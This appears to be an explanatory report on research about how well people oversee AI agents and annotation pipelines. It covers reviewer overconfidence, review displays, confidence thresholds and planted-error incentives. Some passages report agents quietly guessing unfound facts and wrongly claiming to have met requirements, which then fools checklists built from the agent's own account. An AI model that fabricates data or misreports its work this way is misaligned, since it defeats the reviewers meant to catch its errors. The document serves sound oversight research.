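Even people with enough time miss a lot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who used or reviewed the work of a web-browsing agent.

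In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent guessed a youth price it couldn't find. Three people noticed, but none worked out the right answer.

The second study compared ways of summarising what the agent had done. People correctly assessed 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks also differed between designs, which may explain some of the gap. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

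The third study tested an improved checklist with links to the evidence. People identified wrong answers faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Their overall accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% for the ordinary display, but with 12 people that difference is too small to mean much. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found the same overconfidence among 36 people doing programming tasks with an AI agent. When the agent's code had a defect but passed the visible checks, people fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went on the repair.

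People did more than the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 misses, so laziness doesn't explain most of them. But in 23 they did only something general, such as rerunning the example they had been given. One program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the balance should have been zero. In five cases people produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it. A list of specific things that could go wrong will probably help reviewers more than an instruction to be careful.

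Seeing a failure may also make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this needs a larger study.

Some review aids work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cites evidence for people reviewing court cases in which the defendant hasn't responded. The assistant made reviewers more accurate and 24% to 34% faster. In *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), 18 graduate students judged whether updates to an AI agent had preserved its behaviour. The gap between their confidence and accuracy fell from 19 percentage points to eight when they were shown explicit checks and the results.

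The Microsoft checklist may have done less well because it was based on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist also showed it as met. A company should give reviewers evidence that doesn't come from the agent, and test any new display on known errors before relying on it.

### Equal accuracy, unequal review

Two models that are equally accurate can need very different amounts of human review. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level, and answers below a threshold would go to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

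c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is how often reviewers get the right answer. The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, aiming for at least 76% reliability.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Review needed if reviewers are right 90% of the time | 39.2% | 29.6% |
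| Review needed if reviewers are right 80% of the time | 68.8% | 41.6% |

If each review takes six minutes, the second row works out to 392 hours of review per 10,000 outputs for GPT-5.4 and 296 for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted which of its answers were wrong. The published results imply that about 84% of its answers that skipped review were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

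A company choosing between models should therefore compare how much human review each one needs, as well as how accurate it is. It should compare review at several reliability targets, because some models give only a few confidence levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave five, and the only threshold that met the target required human review of every answer.

The 90% figure for reviewers' accuracy is an assumption that nobody measured in this study, and the experiments with agents and code suggest that it may be too high. If reviewers are right 90% of the time and the accepted answers are less accurate than that, no threshold can raise reliability above 90%. The company needs to measure its reviewers' accuracy before it calculates how much review to buy.

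### Why better AI labels weaken the incentive to check

Annotators often start from an AI label and correct it if it's wrong. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that paying them for accuracy stops working as the AI improves. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, an annotator who accepts every label is already 99% accurate, and careful checking can add at most one percentage point.

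Suppose that catching a share e of the AI's errors costs an annotator e² dollars of effort per output, so that catching 80% costs 64 cents. The company pays R dollars for each correct output, and the AI is wrong with probability p. The annotator's expected gain is

R(1 − p + pe) − e²,

which is highest when e = Rp/2. To get annotators to catch 80% of errors, the company has to pay R = 1.6/p.

| AI error rate | Pay needed per correct output |
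|---|---|
| 10% | $16 |
| 1% | $160 |
| 0.1% | $1,600 |

Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, even one with random spot checks or bonuses for a high overall score, the pay needed to sustain annotators' effort grows without limit as the AI's errors become rare. The proof assumes that annotators care only about money and effort, and that the company can't fine them. Pharmacists who worry about patients may check carefully anyway, but they still have an incentive to put in less effort.

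The proposed remedy is for the company to plant wrong AI labels in a small random share of outputs and pay the annotator a bonus for correcting them. If it plants errors in 5% of outputs and pays $32 for each correction, the annotator's gain from effort is 0.05 × $32 × e − e², which is again highest at 80%. The bonuses average $1.28 per output regardless of the AI's accuracy.

The company can make planted errors by altering correct labels or by reusing real mistakes that people have corrected. Altered labels are easy to produce in large numbers but may look artificial. Old mistakes look natural, but the company may not have many of them. Mixing the two kinds makes planted errors harder for annotators to recognise.

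In simulations, combining planted errors with choosing cases by uncertainty cut the cost of equally precise estimates by about 80% on an opinion survey and 70% on protein data. The simulations assumed a formula for annotators' effort, so real savings could be much smaller.

Planted errors also measure what share of mistakes reviewers catch, which the company needs for its audit and its review thresholds. With 100 planted errors and a catch rate of 80%, the estimate is accurate to within about eight percentage points. The company has to leave planted errors out of the model's measured error rate and remove them before anyone uses the output. It should also tell reviewers that some errors are planted and what the bonus is, because the incentive works only if they know this.
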